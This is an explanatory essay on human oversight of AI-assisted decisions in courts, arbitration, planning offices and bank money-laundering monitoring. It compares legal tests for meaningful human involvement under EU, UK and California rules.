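When AI writes the draft, the order of events seems to matter most. Reynolds formed his view before he received a draft, whereas Dale's judge forms hers afterwards. If she first wrote down her findings, gave them to the software and substantially reworked what came back, she would be in much the same position as Reynolds. The sellers could examine Reynolds's fee records, and a tribunal could preserve similar evidence by keeping the judge's prompts, the first draft and her edits.

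The comparison has limits. Milo sat through the hearing and could follow up anything that puzzled him, while a model works from whatever someone uploads. He also worked for only one arbitrator, whereas a court system might use one model for thousands of cases. A bias, such as favouring the party with more briefs, would then affect all of them in the same direction.

### The AI arbitrator

Milo (2026), a lawyer who specialises in AI disputes, argues in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that a South African court would set aside an award if the arbitrator had effectively delegated the decision to AI. He notes reports in April 2026 that Quebec's Superior Court had set aside an award for this reason, in a case where invented precedents again revealed AI's role. But because arbitration depends on consent, Milo thinks the parties can agree to give AI a larger role if they understand what it will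 do.

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, introduced such an arrangement in November 2025. Its AI arbitrator is for low-value construction disputes that don't require witnesses. Milo outlines the process as follows.

1. The software reviews what each side has submitted.
2. It summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy.
3. It drafts an award.
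4. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and finalises it.

The parties' check at the second step addresses the problem of missing facts well. If the summary omits a builder's email about late deliveries, the builder knows the email exists and has good reason to complain. Dale would have noticed the missing 50 days at once. A court could copy this step at little cost, although people without lawyers might need help to use it.

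The human arbitrator still starts from a finished draft. Restricting the service to cases without witnesses makes this less worrying, since nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. A full hearing is also hard to justify when little money is at stake. If two firms disagree over $8,000 of roofing work and an ordinary arbitration would cost each of them $5,000, they may get no ruling without an AI draft. Consent would mean less if a large contractor required the AI arbitrator in its standard terms and its subcontractors could not refuse.

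### Checking suggestions in planning offices

UK planning offices must publish the documents in each planning application after removing personal information. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes software that suggests each document's title and date, lists personal details to remove and marks features on site plans. An officer must confirm every suggestion. The software doesn't draft planning decisions.

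In a controlled test using 440 documents from two authorities, the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. Saving 30 seconds on each of 10,000 documents would free about 83 hours. The software found 97% of names, 94% of addresses and 92% of signatures. Officers accepted 92% of its suggestions. Malmqvist and Barber were still collecting data from daily use at four authorities, so these results may not hold in a busy office. Barber also works for the company whose planning software hosts the tool.

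The main risk is the names the software misses, because they aren't on the list the officer reviews. Out of 1,000 names, about 30 would be published unless the officer also read the documents, which would use up some of the time saved.

The 92% acceptance rate doesn't show how carefully officers checked the suggestions. The software scored 0.84 for finding titles, where 1 means it found every title exactly and added nothing wrong. This suggests that officers may have accepted some imperfect suggestions, but the 92% also covers other kinds of suggestion, and a slightly wrong title can still be good enough. To measure the quality of review, an office could insert a few deliberate errors and count how many its staff catch.

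### Models compared with judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial, which an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

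Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used an experiment in which judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. A model can therefore be much more consistent than experienced judges on a question with a settled legal answer.

People disagree about whether this kind of consistency makes a good judge. If judges depart from precedent because they like a defendant, similar people get different results, and a model's draft might help by showing judges what the law requires. But judges also sometimes depart from a rule because it produces an injustice that the people who wrote it didn't foresee. A single experiment can't easily separate these two motives. Both studies also used invented cases with prepared materials, so the model never had to find the relevant pages among 5,000.

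These experiments compare a model with judges working alone. They can't show what happens when a judge reads the model's draft. A court could test this with closed files by giving some judges a draft that allows the appeal and others a draft that dismisses it, chosen at random. Then

pull of the draft = share who allow the appeal after a draft allowing it − share who allow it after a draft dismissing it

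If 70% of judges allow Dale's appeal after the first kind of draft and 45% after the second, the pull is 25 percentage points. Assuming no judge reacts against a draft simply because it is a draft, a quarter of the judges would follow the draft whichever result it proposed. The court could add a third group with no draft, to see how judges decide unaided, and a fourth that records a result before seeing a draft. It should also test drafts that omit something like the diary, since an ordinary check of references is least likely to reveal an omission.

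### Should judges let AI draft reasons?

One argument for allowing AI drafts is that they could reduce delay. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI would reach every part of lawyers' and judges' work and deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. Even if Dale's ruling is correct, he may go without income for the ten months it takes. Another argument is that judges already let clerks write first drafts, and a judge who thoroughly reworks an AI draft may be more involved in the result than one who lightly edits a clerk's.

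Supporters of open use add that a ban can lead staff to use AI secretly. Neals's intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone. A judge who allows AI can require staff to disclose their use of it and then check the output, as Rodriguez does. He approves each new tool and makes his staff check AI-generated content against Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases. Even so, when he wrote about his experiment, he was not using AI to draft any order he filed.

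Supporters of a ban see writing the reasons as part of making the decision. A judge may begin by thinking that Dale should lose, try to explain why the diary doesn't matter and find that she can't. If the software has already written a plausible paragraph about the diary, she may never try. Opperman cites South Africa's Constitutional Court, which described giving reasons as a discipline that curbs arbitrary decisions. That discipline is weaker if the judge only has to recognise good reasons rather than produce them. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, expresses a similar view in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He accepts AI for summarising large amounts of material but not for the human work of judging.

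This is a good argument against starting with an AI draft, but a weaker one against software that writes up a decision the judge has already worked out. A ban on AI-drafted reasons that allows AI summaries is also incomplete, because a judge can write every word herself and still rely on a summary that left out 50 days.

A tribunal could instead require the judge to read the key documents and record her result and main reasons before she opens any draft. It could also let both parties correct the software's summary, as in the construction arbitrations. The judge would save less time because she would have to read much of the file first, and she might stick to her first answer. For a routine appeal about a late form, the tribunal might reasonably skip the extra steps. In an appeal like Dale's, where the result depends on what one word means and whose account of Dale's walking the judge believes,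 the extra hour or two of reading seems worthwhile.

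## Who sets the rules for shared risk decisions

If a tribunal lets judges skip the extra steps in routine appeals, somebody has to decide which appeals are routine. Organisations that share decisions with software therefore decide individual cases and also set the rules that sort them. A person can sign every case without having any say in those rules, which cover the score at which software passes a case to a person, who is told about unusual cases, what staff may use the software for, and when they must switch it off.

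*Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World* (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025) proposes that people specify the allowable options, the probabilities and how much risk to accept, and that the AI then process the data and pick the option that scores best. This leaves the choices about values to people. But it only works well if the people who set the limits find out how the cases turn out, and in a large organisation they may not.

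Banks' monitoring for money laundering is a good example because regulators have published an unusually frank account of one bank's rules. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes how U.S. Bank limited the number of suspicious cases its staff would see.

### From a transaction to a report

Suppose Lena Ortiz owns a café and banks with Calder, a US bank. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Ortiz deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three days, either because there was a festival in town or because she wants to stay under the reporting threshold.

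1. Software compares the deposits with set rules and past patterns, and gives her account a score of 72 out of 100.
2. If the score reaches Calder's threshold, the software creates an alert. If not, nobody looks at the deposits.
3. An analyst reads the account history and either closes the alert or passes it to a compliance officer.
4. The compliance officer decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. Under the rules FinCEN describes, a bank must report transactions worth at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal funds, are designed to evade reporting, or have no apparent lawful purpose.
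5. The bank decides separately whether to keep Ortiz as a customer.

An analyst sees Ortiz's deposits and can check the date of the festival if the threshold is 70, but she never hears of Ortiz if it is 80. In the second case, the compliance officer could still truthfully say that a person had decided on every report the bank filed, but the only person who decided against investigating Ortiz was whoever set the threshold at 80.

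Crootof and colleagues list three ways a human in the loop may correct an algorithm: catching its errors, adapting its output to the situation and countering its biases. The analyst can do all three for the accounts that reach her. But if the software systematically gives low scores to a certain kind of fraud, she can't correct that, because she doesn't see those accounts.

### What a change of threshold does

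The table shows what Calder's threshold would change in one month. The figures are invented, but the share of alerts worth reporting at a threshold of 70 (about 9%) matches U.S. Bank's later review of transactions it had missed. In that review, 24,000 alerts led to 2,121 late reports. The table assumes that each analyst clears 100 alerts a month and always reaches the right answer, which is generous.

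| Threshold | Alerts | Cases found | False alarms | Cases missed | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 370 | 10 |
| 80 | 3,000 | 400 | 2,600 | 220 | 30 |
| 70 | 6,000 | 530 | 5,470 | 90 | 60 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 590 | 11,410 | 30 | 120 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 would find 130 more cases but require 30 more analysts. If an analyst costs $8,000 a month, each extra case costs about $1,850. Lowering it further to 60 would find another 60 cases at $8,000 per case. If Calder's leaders think a missed case does $5,000 of harm, they should choose 70. This applies the cost rule for deferral to a whole department, with $5,000 as the measure of the bank's risk appetite. The leaders should also consider the harm to innocent customers, since each false alarm means a stranger reads through a customer's finances.

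A cap on the number of alerts is worse than a high threshold because it stays fixed when crime rises. Suppose both alerts and real cases double. With a threshold of 80, Calder would need 60 analysts and would miss 440 cases. With a cap of 3,000 alerts, it would still need only 30 analysts, but they would have time for only a quarter of the alerts with scores in the 80s. Calder would miss about 665 cases, three times as many as before the doubling, while its workload figures stayed the same.

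### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank used caps like this from at least 2009 until 2014. It set its monitoring software to generate a certain number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. The bank had more than $340 billion in assets and, by the Justice Department's count, 32 money-laundering investigators. An employee wrote in notes quoted by FinCEN that the number of alerts staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

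To find out what the caps were missing, the bank's staff sampled alerts from just below the limits and investigated them as if they had qualified for review. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed this way had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank instead ended the tests in April 2012.

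Other rules also kept cases from reviewers. Once an account had generated an alert, certain queries could not produce another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A review of just three queries estimated that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The software never monitored money transfers by non-customers, although the bank considered such transfers one of its riskiest products. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, but the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

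It is hard to tell exactly how much suspicious activity the bank missed because of the caps, since the published rates measure different things. The 50% comes from alerts immediately below the limits, where one would expect the most cases. A consultant later sampled 68 accounts below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%, but that is a weaker test than filing a report. The 9% is the ratio of late reports to new alerts in a wider set of reviews, and one report may cover several alerts. Those reviews led to reports on more than $700 million of transactions but covered only part of the period, so the bank certainly missed more.

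The chief executive may not have known about the caps. In 2013 employees prepared a presentation for him that listed the caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed every mention of them before the chief executive saw it. FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty against the bank in 2018. It later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former Chief Operational Risk Officer, $450,000 for what it said was his failure to prevent the violations.

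Regulators publish the worst cases, so this one doesn't show how common such caps are. The software was much older than today's, but better software wouldn't have helped much, because the bank had decided in advance how many of the software's warnings to read.

### Controls that work only on paper

Banks use several controls to catch problems like these. Each can detect something useful, and each has a cheap imitation.

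| Control | What it can detect | How a bank can satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Rules that nobody is watching | Name someone with no budget and no power to change the threshold |
| Independent validation | Poor scores, false assumptions, thresholds that miss too much | Ask a colleague to sign the developer's own report |
| Internal audit | Controls that staff skip or perform badly | Check that a validation report exists without reading it critically |
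| Separate logs of software output and human response | Reviewers who copy the software | Record the reviewer's answer only after she has seen the software's |
| Override rates by reviewer | People who accept or reject unusually often | Set a target rate, which reviewers then meet |
| Seeded test cases | Reviewers who miss known errors | Use obvious fakes, or announce the test |
| Periodic review | Thresholds that no longer fit the customers or the crimes | Renew the threshold every year without sampling below it |

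U.S. Bank's validation was an imitation of this kind. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had recommended an independent check of the monitoring software, but the employee who managed the software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign that it made sense. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that [he was] validating anything". He explained that an outside review would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and told the colleague "you are sufficient" until a regulator forced the bank to pay for one.

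A named owner needs the authority, resources and time to do the job. FinCEN states that appointing a compliance officer who lacks any of these doesn't meet the legal requirement. The people who operate the system have similar needs. TechDispatch (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists common but wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override the system. An analyst who can close an alert but can't ask for a lower threshold has authority only over individual cases.

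The other controls depend on good logs. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to record what reviewers considered and decided, including any challenge or override, and to test the process on a sample of decisions. For Ortiz, Calder should log the score, the software version and that day's threshold, then the analyst's answer and the time she gave it. If the log contains only "closed, no suspicion", an auditor can't tell whether she reached that view herself or accepted a suggestion. Recording the threshold lets the auditor work out who would have received an alert under a different one.

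Override rates are easy to collect but, as with judges and risk scores, they don't show on their own how carefully people review. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop*, a software vendor's blog post, treats a very low override rate combined with very short review times as the strongest sign that a review has stopped working. It also treats a falling override rate as automation bias, which goes too far because the software may have improved. To tell the difference, the bank has to check how often the software and the reviewers were right.

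Seeded cases, which are errors planted on purpose, help with that, but Calder should pool results over many months before judging anyone. An analyst who normally catches 80% of such errors would catch three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time, so a month's results could easily make a good analyst look poor.

Seeds placed in the analysts' queue can't test the threshold because they have already passed it, so Calder also has to sample accounts that never produced an alert, much as litigators sample the documents their software discarded. This kind of sampling revealed the problem at U.S. Bank, but the bank stopped doing it.

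### Rules that require a person

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the European Union's main anti-money-laundering law, requires "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses automated systems or AI to decide to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely it checks someone (Article 76(5)). The systems may use only the data that the bank gathers under the law's rules on customer checks. Most of the law applies from July 2027.

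A European bank could therefore not let software alone close Ortiz's account. But the clause doesn't cover alerts that the software never raises, or the threshold that prevents them. Under this clause, a bank could have a conscientious person decide every account closure and still use caps like U.S. Bank's. Any rule against those caps would have to come from other duties to monitor customers.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets loan applicants ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. National rules under it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The applicant has to ask, whereas the anti-money-laundering rule covers every decision on its list. A lender might refuse anyone with more than an 8% estimated chance of default. A reviewer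 may correct an applicant's income and bring the estimate down from 10% to 7%. If the income was right all along, the applicant may really be objecting to the 8% limit, which a reviewer usually can't change.

US bank regulators concentrate on how banks manage their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its output with actual outcomes, and monitoring it afterwards. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. The colleague who signed U.S. Bank's validation did not meet at least one of these criteria. Under the guidance, internal auditors should generally assess whether these practices are rigorous, without repeating the validation.

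However, the guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

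The guidance excludes simple rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them, as well as generative AI and AI agents. Both exclusions matter for monitoring. If Calder's alert cap is a number in a settings file, and a language model writes the case summaries that analysts read, the guidance may cover neither. U.S. Bank's penalties, however, were based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which required adequate internal controls and independent testing regardless of the technology.

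The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence" after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. The OCC suggests classifying systems by what happens if they fail, how much authority they have and how closely people oversee them, more than by their technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, and a crude alert cap would rank as high-risk under it. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

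Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC framework creates no new requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may ask about, such as whether the bank has named accountable executives and an owner for each use. A bank may also document what a system is not designed to do and when staff must review its work or suspend it. Under the framework, people who monitor a system without approving each action should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September.

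### Standards for dividing the work

Alibašić's *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* proposes a standard for dividing work between people and AI, with three layers. The technical layer covers how software presents its output, including calibrated confidence, known limitations and alternative scenarios. The procedural layer covers who does what, when a case goes to someone more senior and how people record overrides. The accountability layer covers who answers for harm, what records they keep and how affected people get a remedy.

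The proposal includes default confidence thresholds. At 85% or more, software can handle cases with only periodic audits. Between 60% and 84%, a person and the software deliberate together, and below 60% the person takes the lead. Alibašić calls these defaults illustrative and expects organisations to adjust them. Anti-money-laundering teams would have to, because most of their alerts are harmless. At an alert threshold of 70, about 91% of Calder's alerts are false alarms. Software that relied only on this rate would give every alert a 91% chance of being harmless, so it could close all 6,000, including the 530 real cases. Better software would close fewer real cases, but it could still close any alert with up to a 15% chance of being one.

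His targets for checking compliance have a similar weakness. They allow a calibration error of 0.10, so software could report a 5% chance of crime when the true chance was 15%. Another target requires staff to complete the paperwork for at least 95% of overrides, which a bank could meet with a drop-down menu of reasons.

The most useful part is the decision trace, a record with five fields: the software's output, the person's interpretation of it, the decision, the reasons for any departure from the software, and who authorised it. The person records their own assessment even when they agree with the software, which should make rubber-stamping easier to spot. I would add the threshold in force and who set it, because the choice of threshold could be the most important decision and the five fields may not capture it.

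Alibašić also examines two frameworks that organisations already use. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. He objects that neither specifies how people and software should share a decision. He is right, but the omission is partly a strength, because no general standard could determine whether Calder should choose a cutoff of 70 or 80. A standard could reasonably require someone with authority to choose the cutoff, give reasons and regularly review what falls below it.

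He acknowledges that his own framework is untested, and outlines a pilot of at least a year in a medium-sized city that uses AI to help set its budget. Existing frameworks are already in use. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) links its rules for human review to parts of the NIST framework, and says that before releasing AI-assisted work a reviewer should honestly be able to say "I am responsible for this." That makes clear who is responsible, but a reviewer who only skimmed the work could still say it. Adopting NIST's framework or holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has certain procedures in place. Finding out whether those procedures improve decisions would require comparing error rates with and without them.

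### Software on company boards

A company's board normally approves its risk appetite, so a few companies have attracted attention by announcing that software would join their boards. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) traces the practice to 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has a system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer. Other companies have given software the title of chief executive.

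These titles carry little or no legal authority. Romanova found no country that legislates how autonomous AI may take part in running a company, and ordinary company law often bars AI from holding a real board seat. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. If software "votes" there, the human directors can treat the vote as advice, and they keep all the legal duties.

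The directors could still give the software a veto in practice by agreeing never to invest without its approval, although the company's legal records would show only human votes. Software can also influence a board without a formal role. U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer deleted the alert caps from the chief executive's presentation by hand, but a program summarising the same slides could leave them out by accident.

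## When the law treats a decision as human

A company whose directors always follow the software can still record only human votes. Similarly, if the law restricts only the decisions that software makes alone, a benefits agency can pay somebody to click "approve" on each one. Ruth Dale's refusal is then recorded as a human decision, although nobody has thought about it.

Lawmakers have responded by requiring meaningful human involvement, which means a person must really consider the case and have the authority to change the outcome. They disagree about how to tell whether this has happened, and about what the claimant gets if it hasn't.

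### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which Dale's claim depends on.

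A German woman, known in court as OQ, tested the scope of this article after a lender refused her a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If Article 22 had not covered SCHUFA, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her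 one and the bank generally would not have had the information.

The judges set no percentage for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, observes that the judges took their description of banks' reliance from the German court. The case also involved two separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency whose officers read recommendations from its own software.

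The ruling depends on how heavily people rely on a score. Officers who follow a program because it is nearly always right rely on it as heavily as those who follow it out of laziness, so the more accurate the software becomes, the harder it may be for an agency to show that its output is only advice. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took nearly the opposite approach in *Loomis*.

### Explanations and proof of review

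A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the resulting judgment, which requires an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not do that, but the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dale might then learn that the software would have recommended payment if it had counted the days on which she couldn't walk 200 metres.

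According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), companies that consider the details a trade secret must still disclose them to a court or regulator for assessment.

Dutch courts had to decide whether people were really involved when Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that a judge found that there was human intervention because two members of Uber's risk team had to agree on each closure. When the drivers appealed, Uber again said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber failed to show that the reviews were much more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying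 with the appeal ruling.

The two courts considered much the same procedure. The lower court thought it was enough to have two reviewers, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what they did.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic driver deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the events to 2018 to 2022 and reports that Uber has appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that a spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews.

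### The EU AI Act

Article 22 applies to decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that people use to make them. The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Neither article requires overseers to catch any particular share of errors. Dale's agency could train its officers well, give them an override button and still leave them two minutes per file, though Dale could argue that this isn't adequate support.

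The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or score people's credit. It also includes AI used by judges or on their behalf to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts. Similar uses in arbitration are included too.

An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision. A system may qualify if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment, but never if it profiles people. Software that indexes Dale's file or translates a letter should qualify. A program that summarises her physiotherapist's diary fits much less easily, because what the summary omits could decide her appeal. The supplier might call both programs preparatory, but it has to document why it thinks the exception applies.

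Some national rules for courts are stricter. Barot (2024) notes in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* that French data protection law rules out judicial decisions based on automated processing but makes an exception for individual administrative decisions.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, which include those for courts and benefits (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*). The delay covers Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act but doesn't affect Article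 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

### California and the UK compared

California and the UK have tried to define human involvement more precisely. California's privacy regulator adopted its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

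In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define that phrase further, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposed criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

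| | California's rules | UK Act and ICO draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to decide | Reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
| Information | Reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision | Reviewer takes into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based |
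| Authority | Reviewer can make or change the decision based on that analysis | Reviewer has discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Timing | Review is part of making the decision | Review comes before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it |
| Coverage | No express rule on spot checks | Review covers every decision, so spot checks are not enough |
| Profiling | No separate clause | Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling |
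| If the test isn't met | Person gets notice, access to information and a right to opt out, with exceptions such as a human appeal | Person gets information and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |

The difference between the clauses on information could matter to Dale. Suppose she posts a new letter from her doctor, and nobody gives it to the software. An officer who checks everything the software used would satisfy the ICO's wording without seeing the letter. Under California's wording, the officer would have to read it, because it is relevant to changing the decision. The ICO could still object to a review that missed the letter, since it says its criteria are not exhaustive.

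The ICO is stricter about coverage. It also rules out some weak claims of human involvement, such as the claim that people designed the system or typed in the data. A system that only applies a simple rule that a person set, like a shop's list of accepted payment cards, may not be making a decision of its own.

Under the Act, UK ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions don't count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person the opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if the person never uses it.

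The consequences of failing the test have changed too. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a shift from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". For ordinary personal data, a UK organisation can now often automate a decision if it provides the safeguards. The rules for health data are stricter, so Dale's agency could automate her claim only with her explicit consent, or if a substantial public interest condition applied and either the law required or authorised the decision or a contract made it necessary.

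The ICO's criteria are not yet final. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

### One desk and 200 files a day

Suppose an officer at Dale's agency handles 200 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours. She approves 198 and overrides two, or 1%. She spends an average of 2 minutes 15 seconds on each recommendation.

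These figures look bad, but they don't show how well she reviews the files. If the software is wrong on 1% of them, her two overrides may have corrected its only two mistakes. If it is wrong on 10%, it made 20 mistakes and she corrected at most two. When she overrides less often than the software errs,

largest possible share of errors caught = override rate / software's error rate

Here that is 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. The real share is lower if either override was a mistake. So the agency first needs the software's error rate, which it can estimate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of files from scratch.

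The average time can also be misleading. If she spends 15 minutes on each of 12 difficult files, she has about 86 seconds for each of the other 188. The law may treat her decisions on the 12 as human and the rest as automated. The ICO found this pattern among employers that used software to score job applicants. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications that the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

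The next table shows how each set of rules would apply to the same desk. California's rules cover businesses but not public agencies, so in the California case the officer would have to work for a company, such as a lender.

| Test | What the daily figures suggest | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | 99% agreement resembles the "almost all cases" in the ruling | How officers decide when they can't see the recommendation, and what they did on the file in dispute |
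| AI Act, Article 14 | Very little | Whether the screen shows the system's limits and lets her reject its output or stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The workload may leave her without enough support | Training records, her written powers, staffing levels and what happens when she asks for more time |
| California | She can change at least some outcomes | Whether she can interpret the score, and whether she opened the medical records and other relevant documents |
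| UK | Grounds to suspect rubber-stamping | A record for each file of what she considered before the letter went out, and how far the result relied on profiling |

The agency could hide the software's recommendation on a random sample of files to find out how often officers rely on it and how often they independently agree with it. If agreement fell only from 99% to 97%, officers would probably have reached most of the same results alone. If it fell to 75%, the recommendation would appear to determine the result on about a quarter of files.

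An agency without such records would be in a weak position. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) cites the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber for a similar lack of proof.

The AI Act's duties are probably the easiest to satisfy on paper, because training certificates and an override button cover much of what they require. The ICO's draft is the hardest for a desk like this one to satisfy, because a good review of Monday's files would not make up for only glancing at Dale's.

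In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) points out that the UK's special safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If the decision about Dale passed this test, she would keep any ordinary right of appeal but lose the data protection rights to get information about the automated decision and to contest it on that basis.

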